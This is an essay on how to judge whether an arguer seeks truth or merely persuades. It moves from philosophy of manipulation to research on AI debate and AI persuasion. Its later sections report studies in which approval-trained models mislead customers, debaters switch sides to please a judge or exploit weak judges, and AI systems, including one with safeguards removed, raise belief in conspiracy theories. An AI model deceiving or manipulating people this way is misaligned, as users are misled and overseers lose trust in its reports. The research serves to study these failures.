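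In one of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends that time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising people who lie. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read his journal, you could reasonably say that he had been manipulating you all along, even though everything he told you was true and useful. In another example, a candidate named Green cares only about global warming, which the voters do not want to hear about. She adopts whatever other policies poll well, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters even if those policies happened to be right.

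*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a subtler and probably more common case, in which Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna sincerely believes that her pro-choice view is true and justified. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against it, thinks he would be wrong to do so, and deliberately does not mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation if Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. He thinks Anna wrongs Bob, because Bob would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant, and her strategy would not work if he knew about it.

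Anna is neither a liar nor a bullshitter. She wants Bob to believe the truth as she sees it, and her reasons are good. But she is trying to ensure that her side wins, and she has denied Bob the chance to show her that she is mistaken. Her case is therefore the best argument for looking at how an arguer treats the listener. Breakey allows that she might have a good excuse if she had only five minutes and used them for the points she thought most important, but says this excuse doesn't hold in a long or repeated discussion.

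People can also reason dishonestly with nobody listening. A man who fills his diary with arguments that his failed business was everyone else's fault is a sham reasoner, but he has no one to manipulate. Scholars have not agreed on what manipulation is. Michael Klenk proposes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. This fits Green, who consulted the polls and not the merits. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews the main attempts to define manipulation, finds problems with all of them and raises the suspicion that there may be no definition to find.

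### What the arguer would say if the claim were false

Yudkowsky's clever arguer, unlike the curious inquirer, would have written the same last line whichever box held the diamond. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar idea in his account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity, and it applies to assertions as well as beliefs.

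For a numerical example, suppose an engineer would call a bridge safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. When she says it is safe, a listener should multiply the odds that the bridge is safe by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). If a salesman would call it safe either way, the multiplier is 1, so his word is no evidence that it is. Neither calculation depends on anyone's motives. The humiliating biologist does better by this standard than her self-deceived colleague.

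Sensitivity to the facts must mean that the arguer is more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false, because liars respond to the facts too. If a man calls bridges safe only when he knows they are unsafe, what he says changes whenever the truth does, and a listener who knew his habit could learn as much from him as from the engineer.

An honest person can also fail the test through bad luck. A historian who relies on a skilfully forged letter would make the same claim even if it were false, because the letter would still be in the archive. It is fairer to ask whether she would have said something else if the evidence she saw had pointed the other way. The revised test separates her from an advocate, but it no longer guarantees that what she says is reliable. Gorin's schemer is a harder case. For two months his advice does depend on the facts, so a listener would be right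 to rely on it, and he fails the test only on the day he plans to lie.

### Five tests an observer can run

A listener cannot inspect an arguer's motives, but she can watch whether he concedes points and what he does afterwards. A skilled pretender will grant several small points to seem fair-minded before he defends the one that matters. If he has really conceded something, he will narrow his conclusion or sound less sure of it, and he won't repeat the claim he gave up to the next audience. An arguer who is right may have little to concede, so she should not count a lack of concessions against him until someone has made a good objection.

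A listener can also check whether an arguer applies the same standard to both sides. For example, he may dismiss one study because a company paid for it, but cite other studies that companies paid for. She can also ask whether he would accept the same argument if it led to the opposite conclusion. Someone who only pretends to seek the truth can prepare for these tests by choosing a standard that favours his side and applying it to everyone. For instance, he may insist that only randomised trials count when nobody has run one on the harm in question. She can catch him by asking whether he uses that standard on subjects where he has nothing at stake.

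One sign that an arguer is after truth is that they volunteer the strongest evidence against their own position. Someone who is only pretending to seek truth may raise only an objection they have already learned to answer, so the listener can ask a well-informed opponent for the strongest objection and check whether the arguer mentioned it.

Another test is to ask the arguer to state his opponent's view, and then ask the opponent whether the summary is accurate. This catches people who attack a weak version of what others think. But an advocate also needs to understand the view he is trying to beat, so a good summary doesn't prove that he is open to it. A poor summary may only mean that the arguer is inexperienced.

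Finally, she can ask what would change his mind. A useful answer names specific evidence that could turn up, such as a large trial in which patients who took the drug died more often. Someone pretending to be open-minded can name evidence that nobody will ever collect, or name realistic evidence and then find fault with it when it arrives. It is best to write his answer down at the time. Moral and philosophical claims may not depend on any single observation, but he should still be able to say which of his premises he is least sure of.

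A listener usually learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. Suppose nine in ten people who argue for truth would pass one of these tests, and six in ten who only pretend to would also pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that the arguer is after truth by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), while a failure divides them by 4 (0.4 ÷ 0.1). Passing all five tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who has learned to fake one has probably learned to fake the others.

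But to fake all of these signs well, an arguer has to concede every point he should, raise the best objections and keep to one standard, which gives the listener nearly everything an honest person would have given her. She still has no reason to trust him when more is at stake. Gorin's schemer would pass every test for two months, so the tests that count most are on questions where the arguer stands to lose something by being honest.

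### Four difficult cases

A barrister, the lawyer who argues a client's case in court, fails most of the tests. She does not volunteer the best evidence against her client, and she will not say what would change her mind. She argues to win, and her speech would be much the same if her client were guilty. But she deceives nobody about this. Breakey exempts open advocates because the listener knows that they are selecting their evidence and can look elsewhere for the rest. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser point out that once the parties are in court, they are trying to convince the judge rather than each other, under special rules about proof. So it would be unfair to call her dishonest, and the right response is to weigh her evidence and ignore her confidence. It would be different if a friend asked her over dinner whether the client did it, and she answered as she had in court.

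A devil's advocate argues against a view to find its weaknesses. He breaks Socrates' rule that people should say what they believe, and he may refuse to concede anything while in the role. If his colleagues know what he is doing, his attack helps their inquiry, and Krabbe and van Laar would call it an embedded dialogue. The role becomes a problem when people use it to put forward what they really think while avoiding responsibility for it. An observer can ask the devil's advocate to drop the role and say which of his objections he found convincing. Someone who was testing the view can usually answer, and will usually name some objections that failed.

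The sincere believer with bad arguments is the reverse case. Suppose a man's back pain went away the week after he started drinking a herbal tea, and he is convinced the tea cured it. He wants others to know the truth, but he would fail Aristotle's procedure at once. The listener might show him the same argument for a rival remedy that he thinks is useless. If he sees the flaw in that argument and then in his own, he was arguing for truth and made a mistake. If he drops his argument and immediately finds another, and keeps doing so, he looks more like Haack's sham reasoner, however sincere he is.

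Someone who is "just asking questions" may be the hardest to test, because he claims nothing. A reporter who does not know the answer can fairly ask, "Why did the mayor's brother get the contract?", but the same question can be used to suggest that the mayor is corrupt without having to prove it. Walton explains some loaded questions, such as "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?", as a shift from one type of dialogue to another, and notes that in some contexts asking them may not be a fallacy. Someone who asks about the contract to insinuate corruption presents himself as seeking information when he is trying to persuade. *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) interprets bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense, as a similar kind of insinuation.

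The simplest check is to answer the question. If the records show that the brother made the lowest of six sealed bids, someone who wanted to know will be satisfied or will ask something that follows from the answer. An insinuator moves on to another suspicious fact, or puts the original question to a new audience as if nobody had answered it. The listener can also turn the hint into a claim by asking, "Are you saying that the mayor broke the law?" If he says yes, he has a claim to defend, and the five tests apply to it. If he says no, he has publicly withdrawn the suggestion. Socrates asked leading questions too, but he stated the conclusion he drew from them, so the other person could reject it.

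### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Language models raise the same problem more sharply, because people disagree about whether the models have purposes or beliefs at all. In 2024 three philosophers, Hicks and colleagues, argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next, and its developers built it to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. If the system has no intentions, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to be convincing rather than accurate. Hicks and colleagues conclude that in both cases it is indifferent to whether its statements are true.

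They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, since its function is to seem like an ordinary conversation partner. They also prefer "bullshit" to "hallucinations", the usual word for a model's false statements, because "hallucinations" suggests that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

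The first half of the argument proves less than it seems to. A thermometer doesn't intend to convey the temperature, but people rely on it because its reading changes when the temperature does. Hicks and colleagues reply to a similar objection about rocks that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like assertions. That explains why people might be misled by it, but not whether its assertions depend on the facts. The second half relies on how developers built the system, but developers can also train a model to give correct answers to problems whose answers they can check. Hicks and colleagues accept that a bullshitter may be right more often than chance. But if indifference to the truth is compatible with any degree of accuracy, a user who knows that a model is indifferent still knows very little about how accurate it will be.

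There is also a dispute about whose indifference it is. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu locate the bullshit in the designers' intentions and deny that AI systems have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, disagree, and treat a system's "belief" and "intent" as things that researchers can estimate from how it represents the facts and which outcomes it favours. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the probability *p* that it gives to a statement's being true. Then they record whether it claims that the statement is true in conversation, as *y* = 1 or 0. Their Bullshit Index is

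BI = 1 − |r|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. If the model's claims closely follow its own probabilities, *r* is near 1 and the index is near 0. If they have nothing to do with each other, the index is near 1. A consistent liar would have an *r* near −1 and so would also score near 0, as Frankfurt's distinction requires. A model that sincerely gets things wrong scores low too, because the index compares its claims with its own probabilities and not with the facts.

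Liang and colleagues then varied the facts. An AI shopping assistant had to help a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. In a third of 3,600 scenarios the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, in a third that it lacked it, and in a third there was no information. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training on human approval that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction:

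| The assistant's information | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| None | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, hearing that the product had the feature should have multiplied a customer's odds by about 7.4 (87.5 ÷ 11.8), raising 50% confidence to 88%. After the training, the multiplier was about 1.4, enough to raise 50% confidence to only 59%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues argue that the model had become not so much confused about the facts as "uncommitted to reporting" them. After training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than the other three kinds of bullshit they measured.

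These results count against the broadest version of the claim by Hicks and colleagues. Before the extra training, the model's claims depended heavily on its information, so being a language model was not enough to make it indifferent to the truth. Most of the indifference came from the training. This resembles Haack's point about universities, since both people and systems attend less to the truth when they are rewarded for pleasing others. Liang and colleagues also found that several larger models produced more bullshit of every kind when instructed to serve a company's interests as well as the user's.

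The before-and-after comparison used only two small, older models, trained only for the customer's immediate satisfaction, so it shows what such training can do, not how most chatbots behave. On two broader sets of questions, the training increased each kind of bullshit by only about 4 to 10%. People also often disagreed about what counted as bullshit, although an AI judge matched their verdict whenever at least 80% of them agreed. A sceptic like Bergstrom could also object that the probability *p* is another output, not a belief. If so, the index measures whether a model's answers in one format match its answers in another. That objection does not affect the figures in the table, which compare the model's claims with the information it had.

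### Judging by behaviour alone

When an observer can see only what an arguer does, purpose is the first test to fail. She can still ask what he stands to gain, or what a language model's developers rewarded, but the answer gives her only a reason for suspicion, not proof. Concern for the truth still partly works as a test, because Haack's marks of a sham reasoner are mostly things people do. For example, an observer can see a speaker explain away contrary evidence without settling whether the speaker, human or model, cares about anything.

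The rules of the exchange apply almost unchanged to a chatbot. A listener can tell that it has answered a different question from the one she asked, or misquoted her, without knowing what is going on inside it. But as with the prosecutor, an arguer that follows every rule may still be serving only one side. We can also still judge how the arguer treats the listener if we turn Breakey's point about Anna into an experiment, in which we tell the listener how the arguer chose what to say and see whether the argument still persuades her. If it persuades her only while she doesn't know, the arguer was relying on her ignorance.

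Sensitivity loses the least, and it is easier to test in a machine than in a person. Nobody can take Anna back to the start of her conversation with Bob and give her different facts. Researchers can do this with a language model thousands of times, changing one fact while keeping everything else the same, and they can interpret the result without a theory of its mind. But they learn only about the facts they changed and the situations they set up. A system that behaved like Gorin's schemer would pass unless the researchers thought to test a situation in which it would mislead someone.

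## When a contest between advocates leads a judge to the truth

In a trial, two barristers each argue to win, so each has a reason to look for faults in the other's case. The judge hears both and gains nothing from either result. In this way, people who care only about winning might lead someone else to the truth. Whether they do depends on who is judging and on whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones.

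In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, and that if judges decide wrongly, the speakers who lost are to blame. This makes his claim hard to test, because a defender can explain any victory for falsehood by saying that the losing side argued badly.

But he did not expect truth to win before every audience. Some people cannot follow an argument that depends on expert knowledge. Members of an assembly guard against irrelevant speeches because they are deciding about their own interests, but jurors decide other people's affairs, and he said they often "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". He therefore approved of courts that banned irrelevant speaking.

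The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of open contest in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that even if it is false, people who hold the true opinion forget their reasons unless someone challenges them. Often each side has part of the truth and needs the other for the rest. But Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and claimed only that, over the ages, someone will generally rediscover it. He also thought that a clash of opinions may make passionate partisans more extreme and mainly helps calmer bystanders, who can learn from both sides.

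In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks which ways of winning work better for the side that is right. He calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for both sides, as violence, rhetoric and documentaries do. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Logical debate is asymmetric, because in ideal conditions the side that is right can produce stronger evidence.

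Alexander admits that those conditions may never occur. At a minimum, he wants two people who have chosen to talk, respect each other, accept that they might be wrong and keep to one subject, with no audience cheering them on. Most courtrooms and televised debates don't meet this minimum, so his essay supports argument aimed at truth better than a contest between advocates.

Even a small advantage for the true side can matter if many people judge separately. Suppose the true side wins 55% of debates on some question. In 101 independent debates, it will win the majority about 84% of the time. But if the false side wins 55% of debates, the true side will win the majority only about 16% of the time, and holding more debates will lower that chance further. Repetition also adds little if all the judges make the same mistake.

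The false side can have the advantage. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), a reading of Alexander's follow-up essay, discusses this possibility. Suppose villagers soak a root for three days before eating it because their ancestors did, and nobody remembers that the unsoaked root is poisonous. A reformer who calls the soaking a waste of time would probably win the debate.

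### Rival parties who cannot fake the evidence

Lawyers and economists have often assumed that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this is true. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose a storm damages a rented flat and an arbitrator must decide how much the landlord owes the tenant for repairs. She knows only that the cost is between nothing and £10,000. The true figure is £3,000, and both parties have a builder's itemised report that proves it. The landlord shows her the pages listing everything the storm left intact, which prove that the cost is at most £3,000. If she heard only this and trusted him, she might pick the middle of the remaining range and award £1,500. But the tenant then shows her the pages listing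 the damage, which prove that the cost is at least £3,000. She now knows the exact figure without having to consider anyone's motives.

This works because one of the parties loses money whenever the judge is wrong. If her estimate is too low, the tenant corrects it, and if it is too high, the landlord does. Gentzkow and Kamenica's more general condition is that, whatever the facts are, at least one party must want them known. If an insurer will pay and the landlord would like a new kitchen out of it, both parties want a high estimate, so hearing the second party adds nothing.

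An arbitrator who understands the parties may not need a contest. Suppose she hears only the tenant, and knows that he has the whole report and wants as much money as possible. If he proves only that the cost is at least £2,000, she can infer that he would have proved more if he could, so she awards £2,000. He therefore does best to show her everything. This reasoning fails if she is unsure what evidence he has, because he may have lost a missing page rather than hidden it.

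Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to lead a naive or poorly informed decision-maker to the truth. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for scepticism and prior knowledge. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

When disclosing evidence is costly, adding more parties can even leave a decision-maker worse off, as Kartik and colleagues find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*. For example, two neighbours may each wait for the other to pay for a survey of their shared wall, though either would have paid for it alone.

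The result also assumes that somebody has already collected the evidence. It offers no protection against a prosecutor who designs the investigation to suit himself, unless the defence can order its own tests. Real advocates also interpret documents as well as revealing or withholding them, and a judge who cannot tell a good interpretation from a bad one may learn little from hearing both sides.

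### Why people reason better with someone who disagrees

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved for argument, to find reasons that persuade others and to assess the reasons others give. This would explain why people easily find support for what they already believe and are poor at finding its faults, yet are fairly good at finding faults in what others say. A person reasoning alone therefore tends to become more confident without becoming more accurate. When people who disagree reason together and all want the right answer, the same bias saves effort, because each looks for the best case for one view and the others check it.

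Some of their best evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose the E, often with the 4. The correct answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

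David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave this puzzle to 143 students. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 15 of 20 groups of five or six. If 9% of students can solve the puzzle alone, only about 40% of such groups would include one of them, so many groups must have found the answer by talking, not simply by copying a member who already knew it.

The puzzle suits discussion because anyone can check the answer once someone explains the 7. The answers to many questions can't be demonstrated this way. In their study of American juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel (1966) found that the side with the majority on the first ballot nearly always won, as we would expect if jurors followed the majority at least as much as the arguments. The students also had no assigned side and no reason to defend a wrong answer once they saw the right one, so their success shows that disagreement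 is useful but not that wanting to win is.

### Arguing to win, arguing to learn

To compare the two aims, Matthew Fisher, Joshua Knobe and colleagues (2017) paired people who disagreed about a contested topic and had them discuss it, some competitively and others cooperatively. Afterwards, those who had competed were more inclined to say that the question had an objectively correct answer.

This shows that the way people argue changes how they think about the question, but the researchers did not measure whether either group got closer to the truth. It is also not obvious which attitude is better. Someone who thinks there is a right answer has a reason to keep looking for it, but also a reason to think that anyone who disagrees is wrong. For many questions, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease, there is a right answer, so the competitors' attitude would be correct.

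In *A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method* (1983), the philosopher Janice Moulton objected to contests in her own field. She thought philosophers treated defending a claim against its strongest opponents as the best or even the only way to evaluate it. In her view, this leads people to mistake aggression for competence. It also favours narrow claims that a counterexample could refute, so philosophers neglect whole systems of ideas and other ways of reasoning. She also thought that philosophers who claim Socrates as their model misread him, because he used the elenchus to unsettle people's convictions and get them to think, not to beat them.

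Trudy Govier (1999) replied in *The Philosophy of Argument* that disagreement need not involve hostility. Anyone who argues for a claim must think that people who deny it are mistaken, but can still treat them with respect. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes a proof as a dialogue with a sceptic who looks for counterexamples. By opposing each step, the sceptic helps to produce a better proof.

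These are good answers to the charge of aggression, but they do less to answer Moulton's complaint about what gets examined. An opponent tests the claim in front of him and has little reason to point out that both sides are asking the wrong question. The landlord and tenant will establish the cost of the repairs, but neither may mention that the whole building is unsafe.

Rivals can avoid some of this by planning the test together. Alexander describes two pairs of researchers who had reached opposite conclusions about whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them hold those beliefs more strongly. The four designed a larger study together, checked the results independently, and jointly published their finding that corrections generally do not backfire. Each pair could still want to be right, but had to agree to the method before knowing which pair the results would favour.

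### How AI debate works

People increasingly have to judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do about the subject. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a contest as the solution in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). AI debate works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems take opposite answers to a question.
2. They make short statements in turn or at the same time, and each can respond to what the other said earlier.
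3. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which answer is right.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner, so both systems learn to argue in ways that win.

The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best way to win is to defend the true answer, and the systems will learn to do that even if winning is their only goal.

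The judge also has much less to check than she would alone. Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on ten facts, making 1,000 facts in all. The opponent picks the claim he thinks is false, then the false claim beneath it, then the false fact beneath that. After three exchanges the judge has to check only one fact.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of such a contest with handwritten digits. A program that saw six pixels of an image, chosen at random, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. But the debaters could not lie about what a pixel showed, so the experiment resembled Milgrom and Roberts's model more than a debate in words.

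Narrowing the dispute works only if the opponent can find the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how a debater could exploit this with an "obfuscated argument". Suppose a debater supports a false answer with a chain of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, but neither side can tell which. The opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks five steps at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If she rejects every argument that is too long to check, she will reject many sound ones too. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a format to address this problem, in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.

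### Trials with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They commonly make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with AI advisers that could cite sources. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

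In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which has far more knowledge of such topics than most people, but they had no documents that the judges lacked.

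| Trial | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped judges in both trials, but consultancy did not. In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, the difference came mostly from judges with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats was not statistically significant.

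Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a judge's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

The gain looks larger in the trial by Carro and colleagues, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 judges, and guessing would have given about 46. The debate group also started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The trial is fairly good evidence that debate corrected some mistakes, but weak evidence that it made people reliable.

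Carro and colleagues got more accurate answers when they combined the judges' verdicts. A vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. But when the judges discussed the question with each other after reading a debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Unlike the students with the card puzzle, they probably had no way to demonstrate the answer to one another. People who had read a debate in these experiments were right in 75.0% of the judgments they made with at least 85% confidence, compared with 61.3% of all their judgments.

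### Trials with AI judges

Training AI systems by debate takes enormous numbers of verdicts, and an AI judge is cheaper than a person. Carro and colleagues had weaker AI models judge the same kind of debates. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models hardly changed.

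Panels of AI judges did not solve this. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their opinions were not independent, and outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right (16.5%) than when they were wrong (8.6%). The pattern reversed in panels with different models and personas, where outnumbered judges gave in less often when they were right (11.1%) than when they were wrong (27.8%).

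Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what makes debate work for an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers they could check. In a debate, one system proposed a solution, a critic that was free to agree said whether it was correct, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In a consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They scored the judges on recognising both right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

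Debate beat consultancy by between 7 and 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the judges mainly stopped approving wrong solutions. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap in the programming pairings where it was tried, so the benefit did not come just from having more to read.

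The successful pairings differed from the others in having a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In these pairings, judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves in at least 91% of debates. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once it had a critic to read, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working through the problem.

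The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The three that succeeded also had the most capable models, so general ability may account for part of the difference.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. This result does not support the original proposal, which relies on later exchanges to narrow the dispute. But a single failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, so the opening statements may have left nothing to narrow. A long argument about economic policy might need more rounds.

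### Debaters who argue against what they believe

Mill said that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them and do their utmost for them. When two AI systems believe the same thing and researchers assign them opposite sides, at least one must argue against its belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked four AI models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, kept 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer even after rewording, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides before a weaker AI judge.

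All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which seems to support the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But when another AI model compared individual arguments by the same debater, it preferred those that went against the debater's beliefs, rating them clearer and more relevant. The debaters also tended to give more evidence and attack more when arguing against their own views.

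The two results may fit together if the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. A debater arguing for a view that most AI models hold would then often win, even with worse arguments. In simultaneous debates, the same judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues also think the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role.

In either case, the experiment cannot show that truth has an advantage, because the questions had no agreed right answers. A sincere debater with a false belief would benefit as much as one with a true belief. When the models could choose a position and had information that the judge was likely to disagree with their own, they often switched to the one the judge was likely to favor.

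Speaking order mattered too. In debates where one side answered the other within each round, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing of models. If two advocates always speak in the same order, the result may reflect who spoke last.

### Why the trials disagree

Debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks. In a 2024 trial by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about it correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When judges can see everything the debaters can, they have not consistently done better with a debate than alone. Carro and colleagues offer this difference in information as a reason why human and AI judges differed in their trial. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they started near 85% and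 had little to gain.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. Carro and colleagues suggest that a judge learns nothing new from debaters very close to its own level and cannot follow debaters far above it. Their human judges do not fit this pattern well, because they benefited from the debates even though they presumably knew the least about the topics. But people and AI models differ in more than ability, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the gap.

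Debate's advantage comes partly from being compared with a consultant that had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In the sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it argued for the falsehood. If judges had responded in the same way, a consultant that was right in 70% of cases would have produced about the same accuracy as debate, and one that was right more often would have produced higher accuracy. The trial therefore doesn't show that two opposed advisers would be better than a single adviser that is right 95% of the time.

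Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the proposer defend its own answer. Their three successes are therefore better evidence for debate than its lead over consultancy in the human trials, although they involved AI judges and tasks with checkable answers.

### What to check before relying on a contest

A judge should first ask who would correct her if she were about to make a mistake. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, the landlord will object if she is too generous to the tenant. If neither side would lose from a mistake, as when both want the insurer to pay more, she has to look for it herself or bring in someone who would lose from it.

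The advocate who would correct the judge must also be able to find the error and show it to her. A defendant without money for a DNA test has a strong motive to expose a bad prosecution but no way to do it. If one side has more skill or better access to the evidence, it may win for that reason alone. If the advocates are AI systems, the judge can have them swap sides and speaking order and see whether the verdict changes. She can also test the advocate meant to correct her on cases with known answers, to see whether it recognises errors better than she does.

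She then has to check what the advocates tell her. When a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, she should run the program on it. If an argument is too long for anyone to check, she should ask for a shorter one or leave the question open. She should not treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake as proof that there is none. If there are several judges, they should write down their verdicts before they talk, so that the majority does not sway those who are right. Developers who use the verdicts for training need to watch for debaters that learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

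The most direct way to check whether a debate helps the judge is a trial run. A hospital that wants two AI systems to argue over difficult diagnoses could take 200 old cases in which the final diagnosis is certain. Some doctors would judge them alone, others with one AI adviser that chooses its own answer, and others after a debate. The hospital should count how often each format turns a wrong diagnosis into a right one, and how often it does the reverse. In both trials with human judges, one side was always right. Real advocates can both be wrong, so the hospital should also include cases in which both systems defend a wrong diagnosis, and let the doctors answer "neither".

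## How to test whether an AI's arguments inform or mislead

An AI system can change many people's minds without leaving them better informed. Suppose a listener answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. She then discusses each question with an AI system, which moves 30 of her answers from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. It has changed her mind 60 times, but she still has 60 right answers. If a second system instead changes only 14 of her original answers, 12 from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, she finishes with 70 right.

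Anyone testing an AI system has to measure persuasion and accuracy separately. Persuasion is easier to measure, because the tester only has to ask people what they think before and after the conversation. Many experiments measure only persuasion, often because they use political questions that have no agreed answer. To find out whether a system informs people, the tester has to use questions with known answers and have the system argue both sides. The tester can then measure the truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive an argument for a true claim is than an equally skilled argument for a false one. If the truth advantage is zero, people move as far towards a false claim as towards a true one, and the direction depends on which side the system was told to argue.

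### One AI system on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran this kind of test on 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with an AI system instructed to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a system that argued against a theory was nearly always defending the correct position.

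| Study and AI system | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| 2: Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| 3: GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.55 | 10.98 | +6.4 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
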